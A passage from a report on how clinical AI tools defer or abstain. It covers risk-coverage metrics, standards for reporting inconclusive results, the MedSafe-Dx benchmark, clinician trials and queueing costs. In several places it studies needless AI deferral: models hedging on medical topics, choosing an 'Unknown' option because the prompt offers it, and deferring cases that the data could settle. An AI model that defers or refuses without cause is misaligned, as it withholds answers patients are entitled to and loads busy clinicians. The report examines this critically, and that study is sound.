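| 90% | 60 | 840 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| 80% | 10 | 790 | 10.5% | 16.0% |
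| 50% | 0 | 500 | 10.0% | 16.0% |

Tool B's curve is flat because it defers at random. Tool A's error falls quickly while it defers mostly open cases, then barely falls after that. Going from 80% to 50% coverage avoids 34 errors but adds 300 deferrals. That is worthwhile if an error is 20 times as harmful as a deferral (34 × 20 = 680, more than 300), but not if it is only five times as harmful (34 × 5 = 170, less than 300).

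*Knowing When Not to Answer* reports the area under the curve, where smaller is better, and the error at 80% and 90% coverage. The errors at fixed coverage are more useful to a hospital because the area also counts settings that nobody would choose, such as answering 5% of cases.

A tool can also have a low curve because it is accurate, even if it is poor at identifying which cases to defer. Suppose tool C is wrong in 6% of cases and defers at random. Its curve is flat at 6%, below every point in tool A's column. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) makes this objection with the example of an ensemble, a group of models that vote. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single model, so it may have a lower curve even if it is no better at detecting its own mistakes. The researchers used measures such as the AUROC to compare only that ability. A hospital might still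 reasonably prefer tool C for its accuracy, but it shouldn't pay extra for deferrals that are random.

### Accuracy figures that leave out deferred cases

A vendor could truthfully advertise tool A as 89.5% accurate, because 716 of its 800 answers are right. But when deferred cases are included, the tool gave a correct answer in only 71.6% of cases. A buyer who sees the 89.5% figure without knowing how many cases the tool deferred might expect that accuracy for every patient.

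Medical researchers faced the problem of how to count inconclusive test results long before language models. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) discusses a study of CT scans for bladder cancer. Of 747 scans, five failed for technical reasons and 111 (15%) were readable but inconclusive. Accuracy was 99% when the inconclusive scans were excluded. Effectiveness, the share of all results that were correct, was 84%.

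Shinkins and colleagues then counted the inconclusive scans as positive, because patients with either result would need a camera examination of the bladder. The table shows the result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whose scan is positive, and specificity is the share of patients without cancer whose scan is negative. The predictive values are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct.

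| Inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% | 98% |

A negative scan is about equally trustworthy either way. What changes is the number of healthy people who go on to an unpleasant examination.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) reports a similar pattern for scans of the heart's arteries. Readers could not evaluate 78 of 285 vessels. Including these vessels lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and the positive predictive value from 56% to 27%, while the negative predictive value stayed at 95%. This suggests that the researchers counted every unreadable vessel as diseased.

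*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a harsher method, the "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts every inconclusive result as an error, either a false negative if the patient has the disease or a false positive if not. The rule prevents researchers from overstating a test's accuracy but may understate that accuracy. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of coronary CT with a statistical model that allowed for the missing results. The model's estimates were close to those from leaving out the unreadable scans, and the intention-to-diagnose estimates were lower.

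That result only weakly supports leaving out deferrals. Calcium in an artery may spoil an image that would otherwise have been easy to read, but a tool with a confidence threshold defers the cases that are hardest for it, so the remaining cases are easier by design.

Treating every deferral as an error rewards guessing, as an ordinary exam does. Tool A scores 71.6% by that standard, but 84% with its deferrals switched off. A report on a tool therefore needs both the selective error and the coverage. The best summary is a table like the one for tools A and B, with a separate row for deferrals.

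Shinkins and colleagues also separate inconclusive results from technical failures, which researchers may leave out if the failures are unrelated to the disease. For a language model, a technical failure might be a crash or an unreadable reply. Such failures are often not random. For example, a tool that crashes on very long records fails most often for the patients with the longest histories, who tend to be the sickest.

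### What reporting standards require

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. Item 15 covers how the researchers handled indeterminate results, and item 16 covers how they handled missing data. Two other items are a diagram of what happened to each participant and a table comparing the test's results with the true diagnoses.

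STARD item 15 requires researchers to disclose how they handled indeterminate results but lets them choose the method. They can drop every deferred case and still satisfy the item if they report doing so. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, which explains the item, also encourages researchers always to report how often such results occurred and why. It notes frequencies of up to 40% in past studies and warns that, unless these results occur at random, ignoring them biases accuracy estimates.

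The same explanation suggests calculating a worst case, in which every indeterminate result is wrong, and a best case, in which every one is right. The range is 71.6% to 91.6% for tool A and 67.2% to 87.2% for tool B. These ranges represent the uncertainty fairly, but they overlap too widely to help much in choosing between the tools.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items after consultation with more than 240 people. The item on indeterminate results kept its 2015 wording, according to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. It doesn't specifically require studies to report coverage, how the confidence threshold affects coverage, or the error rate among answered cases. A study could report all of these under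 the existing items, but it could also comply without them.

Many studies don't meet even the older standard. Shinkins and colleagues pooled reviews that covered 1,156 diagnostic studies and found that 35% adequately reported whether there were inconclusive results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies published in one radiology journal in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% reported how the researchers handled indeterminate results. Some of the others may have had no indeterminate results, but readers can't tell if the paper doesn't mention them.

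### Equal escalation, unequal safety

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) reports two real models with identical rates and very different results. It tests escalation, meaning whether a model sends on the right patients, rather than abstention when data are missing. The same arithmetic applies, with serious and benign cases in place of open and settled ones.

Twenty models each read 900 summaries of the kind a general practitioner might enter, with age, sex, symptoms and history but no examination or test results. Each model listed up to five diagnoses and could flag one as concerning. A flag that named a dangerous condition counted as an escalation. Of the cases, 640 were serious and 260 benign. The table shows five of the models and one fixed policy.

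| Model or policy | All cases escalated | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% | 1.9% | 27.7% | 73.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.1% | 2.0% | 29.2% | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.7% | 10.2% | 23.5% | 40.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 7.7% | 43.1% | 33.6 |
| Escalate everyone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and gpt-oss-120b each escalated 703 of the 900 patients, but GPT-6.1 Sol missed 13 serious cases and gpt-oss-120b missed 49. The totals were equal because gpt-oss-120b also escalated 36 more benign patients. Cortico's results table labels the escalation rate as a share of serious cases, but the counts match only if it is a share of all cases.

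This tie depends on the mix of cases. In the test, 71% of patients were seriously ill, far more than in a general practice. If 5% were seriously ill and the models behaved as they did in the test, GPT-6.1 Sol would escalate about 33% of patients and gpt-oss-120b about 46%, so the worse model would look more cautious.

### How MedSafe-Dx sets its zero point

The score gives 7 penalty points for missing a serious case and 1 point for escalating a benign patient or escalating a serious patient for the wrong reason. The average penalties for serious and benign cases each count for half of the score, however many of each the test contains.

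A score of zero means the same penalty as escalating every patient with the same flag, a possible heart attack. That policy misses nobody, but it flags the wrong danger in 74.4% of serious cases and escalates every benign patient, so its penalty is (0.744 + 1)/2, or 0.872. A score of 100 means no penalty, and a negative score means that a hospital would do better to escalate everyone with that flag.

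For GPT-6.1 Sol, the misses add a penalty of 7 × 0.0203, or 0.142. Another 10.3% of serious cases had the wrong reason, which brings the average penalty for serious cases to 0.245. The average for benign cases is 0.292, so the overall penalty is about 0.269. That is 69.2% lower than the fixed policy's penalty, so the score is 69.2.

A zero point of this kind is useful because it gives no credit for indiscriminate caution. A similar baseline for deferral would be a tool that defers every case. Cortico took the 7:1 ratio from research on emergency triage, where hospitals tolerate treating about 5% of serious patients with too little urgency and about 35% of others with too much. The ratio does not measure harm, and Cortico calls it provisional.

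gpt-oss-120b made more errors of all three kinds than GPT-6.1 Sol, so it would rank lower at any ratio. Other rankings depend more on the ratio. GLM-5.3 scores higher than gpt-oss-120b despite missing 16 more serious cases, but the order would reverse if the penalty for a miss were more than about 12 points. A simple statistical program that used only the frequencies in the dataset missed 21.7% of serious cases and still scored 12.8, above the policy that misses no serious cases. The program would score below zero at a ratio much above 8:1.

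### The cases that MedSafe-Dx leaves out

MedSafe-Dx leaves a case unscored when the right answer can't be determined from the summary. One rule excludes anaemic patients who feel faint and have no sign of bleeding, because the decision depends on a haemoglobin result that the summary lacks. The final rules excluded 97 cases in a sample of 470. A tool most needs to defer or request a test in these cases, but the models had no way to request one.

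Leaving these cases out also makes the models look safer than they are, much as leaving out inconclusive scans makes a test look more accurate. In an audit of 150 cases, 27.0% of model answers were unsafe on excluded cases, compared with 14.8% on those included in the score. Cortico reports this and calls it the benchmark's main limitation.

There are other reasons for caution. The company that designed, ran and published the test, Cortico, builds clinical software. The patients are synthetic, and each has only one of 49 possible conditions. A patient who needs a cancer referral within two weeks counts the same as one whose airway is closing. Two language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced the reference for judging the rules, and they rank second and fourth. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped draft the rules. Clinicians are still checking the ratings.

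In a blind review of 250 new cases, the rules agreed with that AI-written reference on 96.6% of the scored cases that the reference could decide. That shows the rules are consistent with the judgement of two models, but doctors may disagree with both. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked first and second in an earlier version of the benchmark that used simpler labels. They ranked ninth and nineteenth with the new labels and many newer competitors. These problems matter less for the comparison between GPT-6.1 Sol and gpt-oss-120b than for the order of the top models, because the gap between the two is large and neither wrote the reference.

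The average also hides where the errors occur. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 13 serious cases, or 2% of the total, and 11 of those were patients with pancreatic cancer. The test included 25 such patients, so the model missed 44% of that group.

### Deferral rates in different groups of patients

Groups of patients can also differ in how complete their records are. Suppose 200 of the hospital's original 1,000 patients have thin records, perhaps because they seldom see a doctor or have moved between health systems. Among these patients, 40% of cases (80) are open, compared with 8.75% (70) among the other 800, so the total is still 150. For each type of case, open or settled, each tool behaves the same way in both groups.

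| | 200 patients with thin records | 800 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred by tool A | 42% | 15% |
| Premature judgments by tool A | 3% | 0.6% |
| Deferred by tool B | 20% | 20% |
| Premature judgments by tool B | 32% | 7% |

Tool A defers patients with thin records almost three times as often as other patients, which looks like discrimination. Tool B defers both groups at the same rate and would pass a simple fairness check, but it gives almost a third of the patients with thin records an answer that their data can't support. Equalizing tool A's rates would mean either answering more cases that the data can't settle or deferring patients for no reason.

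Tool A's gap is still unfair in its effects, because patients who already get less care wait longer for an answer. The cause is how the health system collected their data. Changing the threshold can't supply a missing kidney result, so the remedy is to fill in the missing data, for example by asking those patients more questions or arranging the tests they lack.

The tool itself can also cause a gap in deferral rates between groups. If a model was trained mostly on notes written in one style, it may be less confident about patients whose notes look different, even when the facts are complete. It would then defer more settled cases in that group. A hospital can distinguish this from a difference in the records by calculating r and u separately for each group.

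Equal deferral rates can also hide unequal errors. Suppose a tool would be wrong for 10% of patients in each of two groups if it answered everyone. It defers 20% of each group, but its confidence predicts errors only in the larger group, so deferring the least confident cases lowers the error rate among answered patients only in that group.

| | Larger group (900 patients) | Smaller group (100 patients) |
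|---|---|---|
| Errors if the tool answers everyone | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Patients deferred | 180 | 20 |
| Errors that deferral prevents | 60 | 1 |
| Errors among remaining answers | 30 of 720 (4.2%) | 9 of 80 (11.3%) |

Across both groups combined, the selective error falls from 10% to 4.9%, so deferral appears to have halved the risk. This average does not show that the answers for the smaller group have become slightly less reliable.

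Reporting standards allow these calculations but do not require them. Under STARD-AI, researchers report details of bias and fairness assessments "if undertaken", so those who made none may leave the item blank, as one preprint's researchers did in their completed checklist. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, also covers fairness. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a 2026 review of nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports, found that only one study fully reported how the researchers addressed fairness and six did not mention it.

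Estimates for small patient groups are unreliable. If a tool defers 18 of the 20 cases it should defer in a group, its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A hospital may need to pool many months of cases, or review more records from that group, before it can tell a safe tool from one that misses almost a third of the patients it should defer.

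## What happens after the tool defers

Someone still has to decide a deferred case. The patient benefits only if that person decides better than the tool would have, and in time to affect care. In the amoxicillin example, the clinic's pharmacist could review the case within minutes. In practice, the person who receives a case may be busy or mistaken, and some deferred cases may reach nobody.

Suppose a tool defers 100 cases and would have been right on 60 of them. If 90 reach someone in time, and that person is right 80% of the time, 72 patients get a correct decision. If only 75 reach someone in time, 60 patients do, and the deferrals have achieved nothing. Let f be the share of deferred cases that reach a person in time, q that person's accuracy on them, and p the accuracy the tool would have had. If a case that arrives too late counts as a wrong decision, deferring produces more correct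 decisions only when:

f × q > p

(The confidence threshold that allows for clinician error also counts the harm of the delay itself, which this simpler test leaves out.)

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) that most evaluations of deferral are simulations, in which researchers combine a tool's answers with decisions that clinicians made on their own. This assumes that clinicians decide deferred cases exactly as they would without the tool, and in effect that f is 1.

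### Does a deferral message change the decision?

To test the first assumption, Jabbour and colleagues asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, drawn from 45 real hospital patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, the chronic lung disease COPD, any combination of these or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment.

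Every clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without a tool. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a tool's predictions for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw only some of the predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones that made up about 11% of those hidden. No real tool could defer that accurately, so the experiment separates the clinicians' reaction from the tool's mistakes in deferring. The table covers only the conditions for which the tool's prediction was selected for hiding.

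| Measure | No tool | Prediction shown | Tool defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions misled clinicians into giving more unnecessary treatments, and hiding those predictions removed the increase. But clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without a tool. Jabbour and colleagues consider missed treatment more dangerous than unnecessary treatment in respiratory failure, where a late antibiotic can do more harm than an unnecessary one.

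The researchers suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read "defers" as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on screen may have distracted them from the condition on which the tool deferred. The second explanation would matter for any tool that answers only part of a question. If a tool rates the pneumonia of the woman in the running example as severe but abstains on amoxicillin, her clinician may concentrate on the severity rating and forget to consider whether to give amoxicillin.

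The order of the cases is a weakness of the study. Every clinician did the cases without a tool first, and the rate of missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups, to 41% and 42%. Fatigue late in the survey could have contributed to both increases, and a third group that continued without a tool would have shown whether it did. The main analysis also compares each group only with the cases without a tool, so it's unclear whether the improvement from 50% to 55% is more than chance.

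Prior experience with decision support tools may reduce the number of treatments clinicians miss after a deferral message. The message raised the rate of missed treatments by 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool before, and by 13 points among the other 181. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

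An earlier experiment outside medicine had a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80 photographs that each person saw. Participants learned of the deferral for only half of the photographs and, independently, saw the model's guess for half. The table shows their accuracy, with the second row calculated from averages in the paper.

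| | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Guess hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Guess shown | About 56.5% | About 59% |

Participants were more accurate when told that the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. They were less accurate when shown the model's guess. When the guess was wrong and they weren't told of the deferral, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance (50%). Correct guesses helped less than wrong guesses hurt, because participants already tended to be right about the photographs the model guessed correctly.

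Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. In their full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred, so its guesses would do somewhat less harm in normal use. The researchers don't expect the same pattern with other data or with experts.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. The wildlife model deferred on the only question in the task, so people who were told only that it had deferred had no other prediction to rely on. The hospital tool deferred on one condition but still displayed predictions for others.

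The wildlife study also shows how misleading estimates of q from ordinary cases can be. Individual volunteers who had labeled the whole collection agreed with the consensus label about 96% of the time. On the deferred photographs, the experiment's participants were right about 60% of the time. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had picked an unusually hard set of photographs, but any tool that defers well will send people cases harder than average.

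### Passing on more than the case

Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, argue that a tool should help the person who takes over, as a colleague would. Their system reads radiologists' reports of spinal scans and decides whether each report describes a narrowing that could press on a nerve. When it defers, it gives the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report described a narrowed opening and a compressed nerve but never named the condition. The system presented both points and gave a probability of 60%.

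Twenty researchers with biomedical training, none of them spine specialists, reviewed the system's 30 least certain predictions. They answered first, then moved on if they agreed with the system. If they disagreed, they saw its reasons and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with the guidance than either they or the system did alone. They also responded differently to the guidance depending on whether the system was right, so they weren't simply accepting its answers.

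The system's opinion helped in this pilot but hurt in the wildlife experiment, perhaps because the pilot's participants answered first and so had their own view to compare it with. But the pilot had no group that was only told "the system disagrees, please check again", so part of the gain may come from the second look. The procedure also can't correct a mistake that the person and the system share. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants saw guidance only when either they or the system was right, but not both.

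When a fact is missing, neither reasons nor a probability will settle the case, so the most useful thing the tool can hand over is a statement of what is missing. For the woman with pneumonia, it could send the pharmacist this note: "Is amoxicillin safe? The hospital lists a penicillin allergy but no reaction. Her general practitioner lists no allergies. Her last kidney test was three years ago. Ask what happened when she took penicillin, and order a kidney test." The note contains no guess that could mislead the pharmacist, and it saves her from searching two records. None of the three experiments tested a message like this.

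### From past cases to real clinics

Much of the optimism about deferral in medicine comes from studies of past cases. Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, a program that either accepts an AI system's reading of a medical image or sends the image to clinicians. It applies learning to defer, the approach described earlier, by using past cases to find the range of the AI's confidence scores in which clinicians were right more often than the AI.

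On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved results for three of five commercial AI systems. No rule based on confidence scores could have significantly helped the other two, because deferral needs a score that shows where clinicians do better than the AI.

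These are estimates of what would have happened, and Google DeepMind describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The radiologists had read the mammograms as usual, without knowing that a program would later pass them the difficult ones. The experiment on respiratory failure suggests that they might have decided differently if they had known.

Later work has extended the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar program for staging liver scarring. The program reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0% in the test data. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at recognizing early scarring. Whether a radiologist or the model should assess a case therefore depends on what the patient might have, which the tool can only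 estimate roughly when it defers.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, the first randomized trial to build AI software into a screening program. The software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. The program found more cancers with less work for radiologists, while recall and false positive rates stayed stable.

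MASAI is good evidence that software can direct radiologists' attention to the right images. It is weaker evidence about deferral, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the software never made the final decision. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the images from the effect of the decision support.

### Messages that clinicians do not act on

A message can have little effect even when it reaches the right person. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers, who are practitioners with a three-year diploma. Fifty-two of the officers had the tool, which ran on GPT-4o and marked its advice green for no issues, yellow for minor issues and red for critical concerns.

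A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly safe and appropriate in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. They were neutral on the rest. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases and unjustified in the other 716. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses came from officers who set aside some or all of it.

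The Kenyan trial tested alerts, which give clinicians an assessment they can accept. After a deferral, clinicians have to find the answer themselves, so the trial can't show how well they decide deferred cases. It does show that clinicians may not act on a message on their screen, even when the message is sound and marked as critical.

Clinicians might ignore deferrals more often than alerts because deferrals require more work, or less often because deferrals contain no advice to disagree with. If clinicians ignored deferrals as often as these officers ignored red alerts, f would be 0.768. A tool that would have been right on 60% of the deferred cases should then defer only if the clinicians who respond are right more than 78% of the time (0.60/0.768).

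The similar rates of treatment failure in the two arms don't show that the ignored alerts were harmless. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool did improve some of the officers' written work. Experts rated their diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly than the control group's.

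### When nobody gives the advice

If no one acts on a deferral, the patient goes without whatever the tool could have recommended. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the study of 31 models described earlier, measured the harm of missing advice. In that study, a dummy program that always advised doing nothing severely harmed more patients than any of the models did.

The 100 cases were real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. A model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a beneficial one, and the ratings determined how severe the error was.

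Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors but only about half of all harmful errors. A typical omission was failing to recommend a critical test. The list of actions partly explains the high share of severe errors, since for a program that chose actions at random, the share was still 63.9%. But the models left out important actions more than chance would explain.

The claim that doing nothing was worse than every model holds for the number of patients harmed, but not for the total number of severe errors. The dummy program, which did nothing, made 29 severe errors, while the two worst models made about 40 each. Those models harmed fewer patients than the dummy program because they sometimes made several errors on the same patient.

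Wu and colleagues describe no separate score for abstention. If a model had replied "I can't tell from this information", every beneficial action it left out would have counted against it, just as if it had wrongly reassured the patient. The reply "send her to a specialist" would have earned credit only where the physicians had rated that referral as appropriate. In their simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, referral to the emergency room counts as harmful.

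NOHARM shows only the harm of deferrals that nobody follows up. It also provides little evidence about incomplete records. The researchers wanted to preserve the gaps in context found in real questions, but they added case details or adjusted the specialists' recommendations in 61% of the cases.

In a smaller part of the study, ten internal medicine doctors answered 30 of the study's cases with ordinary reference tools and no AI. On the study's safety measure, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. Deferring from the weakest models to these doctors would probably have helped. Deferring from the best model might have made care worse on average, but a tool that defers well would pass on only its least certain cases, and the doctors might do better than the model on those. Results could also differ if those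 cases went to a specialist.

A second model can also review a case before a person does. In NOHARM, some models checked and revised another model's advice to prevent harm. The five best teams of three models scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models. This comparison overstates the teams' advantage, because the researchers tried far more teams than single models, and the best of a large group will score well partly by luck. But a second model's review takes seconds, and if it can reliably settle some of the deferred cases, fewer patients have to wait for a person.

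### How extra deferrals lengthen everyone's wait

Suppose a tool handles 50 cases an hour for a group of clinics, and one pharmacist reviews the cases it defers. A review takes her six minutes on average, so she can manage ten an hour. If λ is the number of deferred cases per hour and μ is the number she can review, the average time from deferral to decision is:

W = 1/(μ − λ) hours

This standard queueing formula assumes that cases arrive at random times and that some reviews take much longer than others. The table applies it to the pharmacist.

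| Deferral rate | Deferred cases per hour | Average time to a decision | Patients without a decision at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| 16% | 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 18% | 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 19% | 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 20% | 10 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

At a deferral rate of 20%, the pharmacist has just enough time on average to review the deferred cases. She still falls behind whenever several arrive together, and she can't use quiet spells to review cases that haven't arrived yet.

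As deferrals increase, the wait rises slowly at first and then very fast, so a small change in the tool's confidence threshold can make it much longer. Going from eight deferrals an hour to nine adds one patient, who waits an hour, and adds half an hour to the wait of each of the other eight. One extra deferral per hour therefore adds five hours of waiting, four of them for other patients.

Counting the other patients' waiting time lowers the confidence threshold below which the tool should defer. Suppose that a wrong answer has a harm score of 20, as before, each hour of waiting has a score of 0.2, and the pharmacist is always right. If the developer counts only the new patient's hour, the threshold is 1 − 0.2/20, or 0.99. If the developer counts all five hours, the harm of deferral is 1 and the threshold falls to 0.95. A case in which the tool has 97% confidence should therefore be deferred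 if only the new patient counts, but deferring it does more harm than answering when the other patients are included.

The obvious way to save time is to reduce unnecessary deferrals. In the earlier comparison, 60 of tool A's 200 deferrals (30%) were cases that could have been decided from the available data. If the same share applied here, removing them would cut deferrals from eight an hour to 5.6 and the average wait from 30 minutes to about 14. Patients who do need a pharmacist would benefit most.

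The pharmacist can also take urgent cases first. This protects the patients at greatest risk if the tool or a nurse recognizes them, but the others wait longer. A clinic should also decide in advance what happens when nobody has opened a case after, say, 30 minutes. For example, the doctor on duty could get an automatic call. Otherwise, f will fall on the clinic's busiest days.

Many of the people who would receive deferred cases have little time to spare. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites one study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. It also cites a study of more than 35,000 academic radiologists, which found a 60% increase in workload between 2008 and 2020. A tool can reduce that load if it safely takes over cases that radiologists now read. But if a hospital adds a tool to decisions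 that no radiologist handled before, every deferral creates new work for radiologists who may already be short of time.

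## When deferral is evidence of safe behaviour

Every deferral takes up a clinician's time, so a hospital needs to know whether the tool had a good reason for it. The software's log shows only that the tool deferred. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The tool recognized that the data were insufficient.
- The prompt or the answer options invited it to defer.
- Its developer trained it to hedge on medical topics.
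- It reacted to a surface cue, such as a short record or an empty field.
- The software failed, for instance because it could not open the patient's file, and displayed a standard message advising the user to consult a clinician.

A deferral is evidence that the tool recognized the gap only to the extent that the deferral would be less likely under other explanations. Suppose a hospital thinks a tool is equally likely to recognize gaps or to hedge on drug questions whether or not data are missing. The hospital asks a drug question about a patient with no kidney result, and the tool defers. If both kinds of tool would defer 90% of the time, the two explanations remain equally likely.

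The hospital then adds a normal kidney result and asks again. A tool that recognizes gaps would now answer 95% of the time, and one that hedges 10% of the time. If the tool answers, the odds are 9.5 to 1 (0.95/0.10) that it recognizes gaps, a probability of about 90%.

### Changing one thing at a time

CURB-65 suits this kind of test because we can work out by arithmetic which facts matter. A 71-year-old woman who is breathing fast but isn't confused and has normal blood pressure scores two points. Her urea result is missing and could add a third, which would classify her pneumonia as severe. The table shows how five invented tools, each of which defers for only one reason, would respond to versions of her case.

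| Version of the case | Recognizes gaps | Hedges on medical topics | Follows the "cannot determine" option | Reacts to an empty field | Cannot open the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, urea missing | Defers | Defers | Defers | Defers | Defers |
| Urea result added | Answers | Defers | Defers | Answers | Defers |
| Urea still missing, but confusion adds a third point | Answers | Defers | Defers | Defers | Defers |
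| As in the top row, without the "cannot determine" option | Defers | Defers | Answers | Defers | Defers |
| As in the top row, but the question is how old she is | Answers | Answers | Defers | Defers | Defers |

All five tools respond the same way to the original case. Adding the urea result rules out three of the explanations, and the case of the confused patient distinguishes between the remaining two, because her urea field is empty but no longer matters. A researcher can test whether a tool is reacting to short records by deleting irrelevant material, such as old eye tests, from a complete record and checking whether the tool starts to defer.

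Real tools defer for a mix of these reasons, so a hospital has to count deferrals across many cases. If a tool defers 80 of 100 open cases and still defers 50 of them after someone restores the missing fact, its absence accounts for only about 30 of the 80 deferrals.

The test designer has to know everything that is missing. If the tool is asked whether amoxicillin is safe for the woman with two conflicting allergy entries, it should still defer after her kidney result is added, because nobody knows what happened when she took penicillin.

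A tool may abstain more readily when a gap in the data is obvious than when it is hidden. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports that models abstained far more readily when a wall or tunnel visibly hid an object than when a video stopped too early. In a patient record, an obvious gap might be a field marked "result pending", and a hidden one might be a test that nobody ordered. A hospital should include both kinds of gap when it tests a tool.

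Distinguishing technical failures from deferrals requires checking the raw output. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) made 19,836 requests for ratings of mental health treatments, and all but one eventually produced a rating. For that request, Claude Fable 5 returned a refusal on two attempts and no rating on two others. Counting all four as deferrals would combine refusals with missing output.

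### When an extra option invites deferral

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems in which every conclusion was definitely true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average. Adding this option had little effect on the four-option medical questions in MedQA. The table shows how often each model chose "Unknown".

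| Model | Formal logic (FLD) | Logic in everyday language (FOLIO) | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4% | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 69.4% | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.6% | 15.4% | 1.0% |

When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean", the models chose "Cerulean" almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown", and one reply described it as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

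Ling and colleagues argue that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention, partly because the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on once they could no longer abstain. But guessing between true and false would give 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 66%, so the models may have been unsure about most of these problems. Also, if an error is 20 times as harmful as a deferral, a tool with a 66% chance of being right should defer.

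The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, so offering the option inflates abstention but doesn't make it random. ClinDet-Bench and CliniCARE-Bench likewise offer two definite verdicts and a way to abstain, so some of their needless abstentions may come from the format, as some did in MedAbstain.

To check for this, a researcher can remove the option to abstain and let the tool reply in its own words. The tool passes if it still objects that the urea result is missing. Forcing it to choose between "severe" and "not severe" would be unfair because it couldn't abstain. *TRAPSBench* suggests that a yes-or-no question may also discourage a model from volunteering that it can't tell.

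### CLEAR

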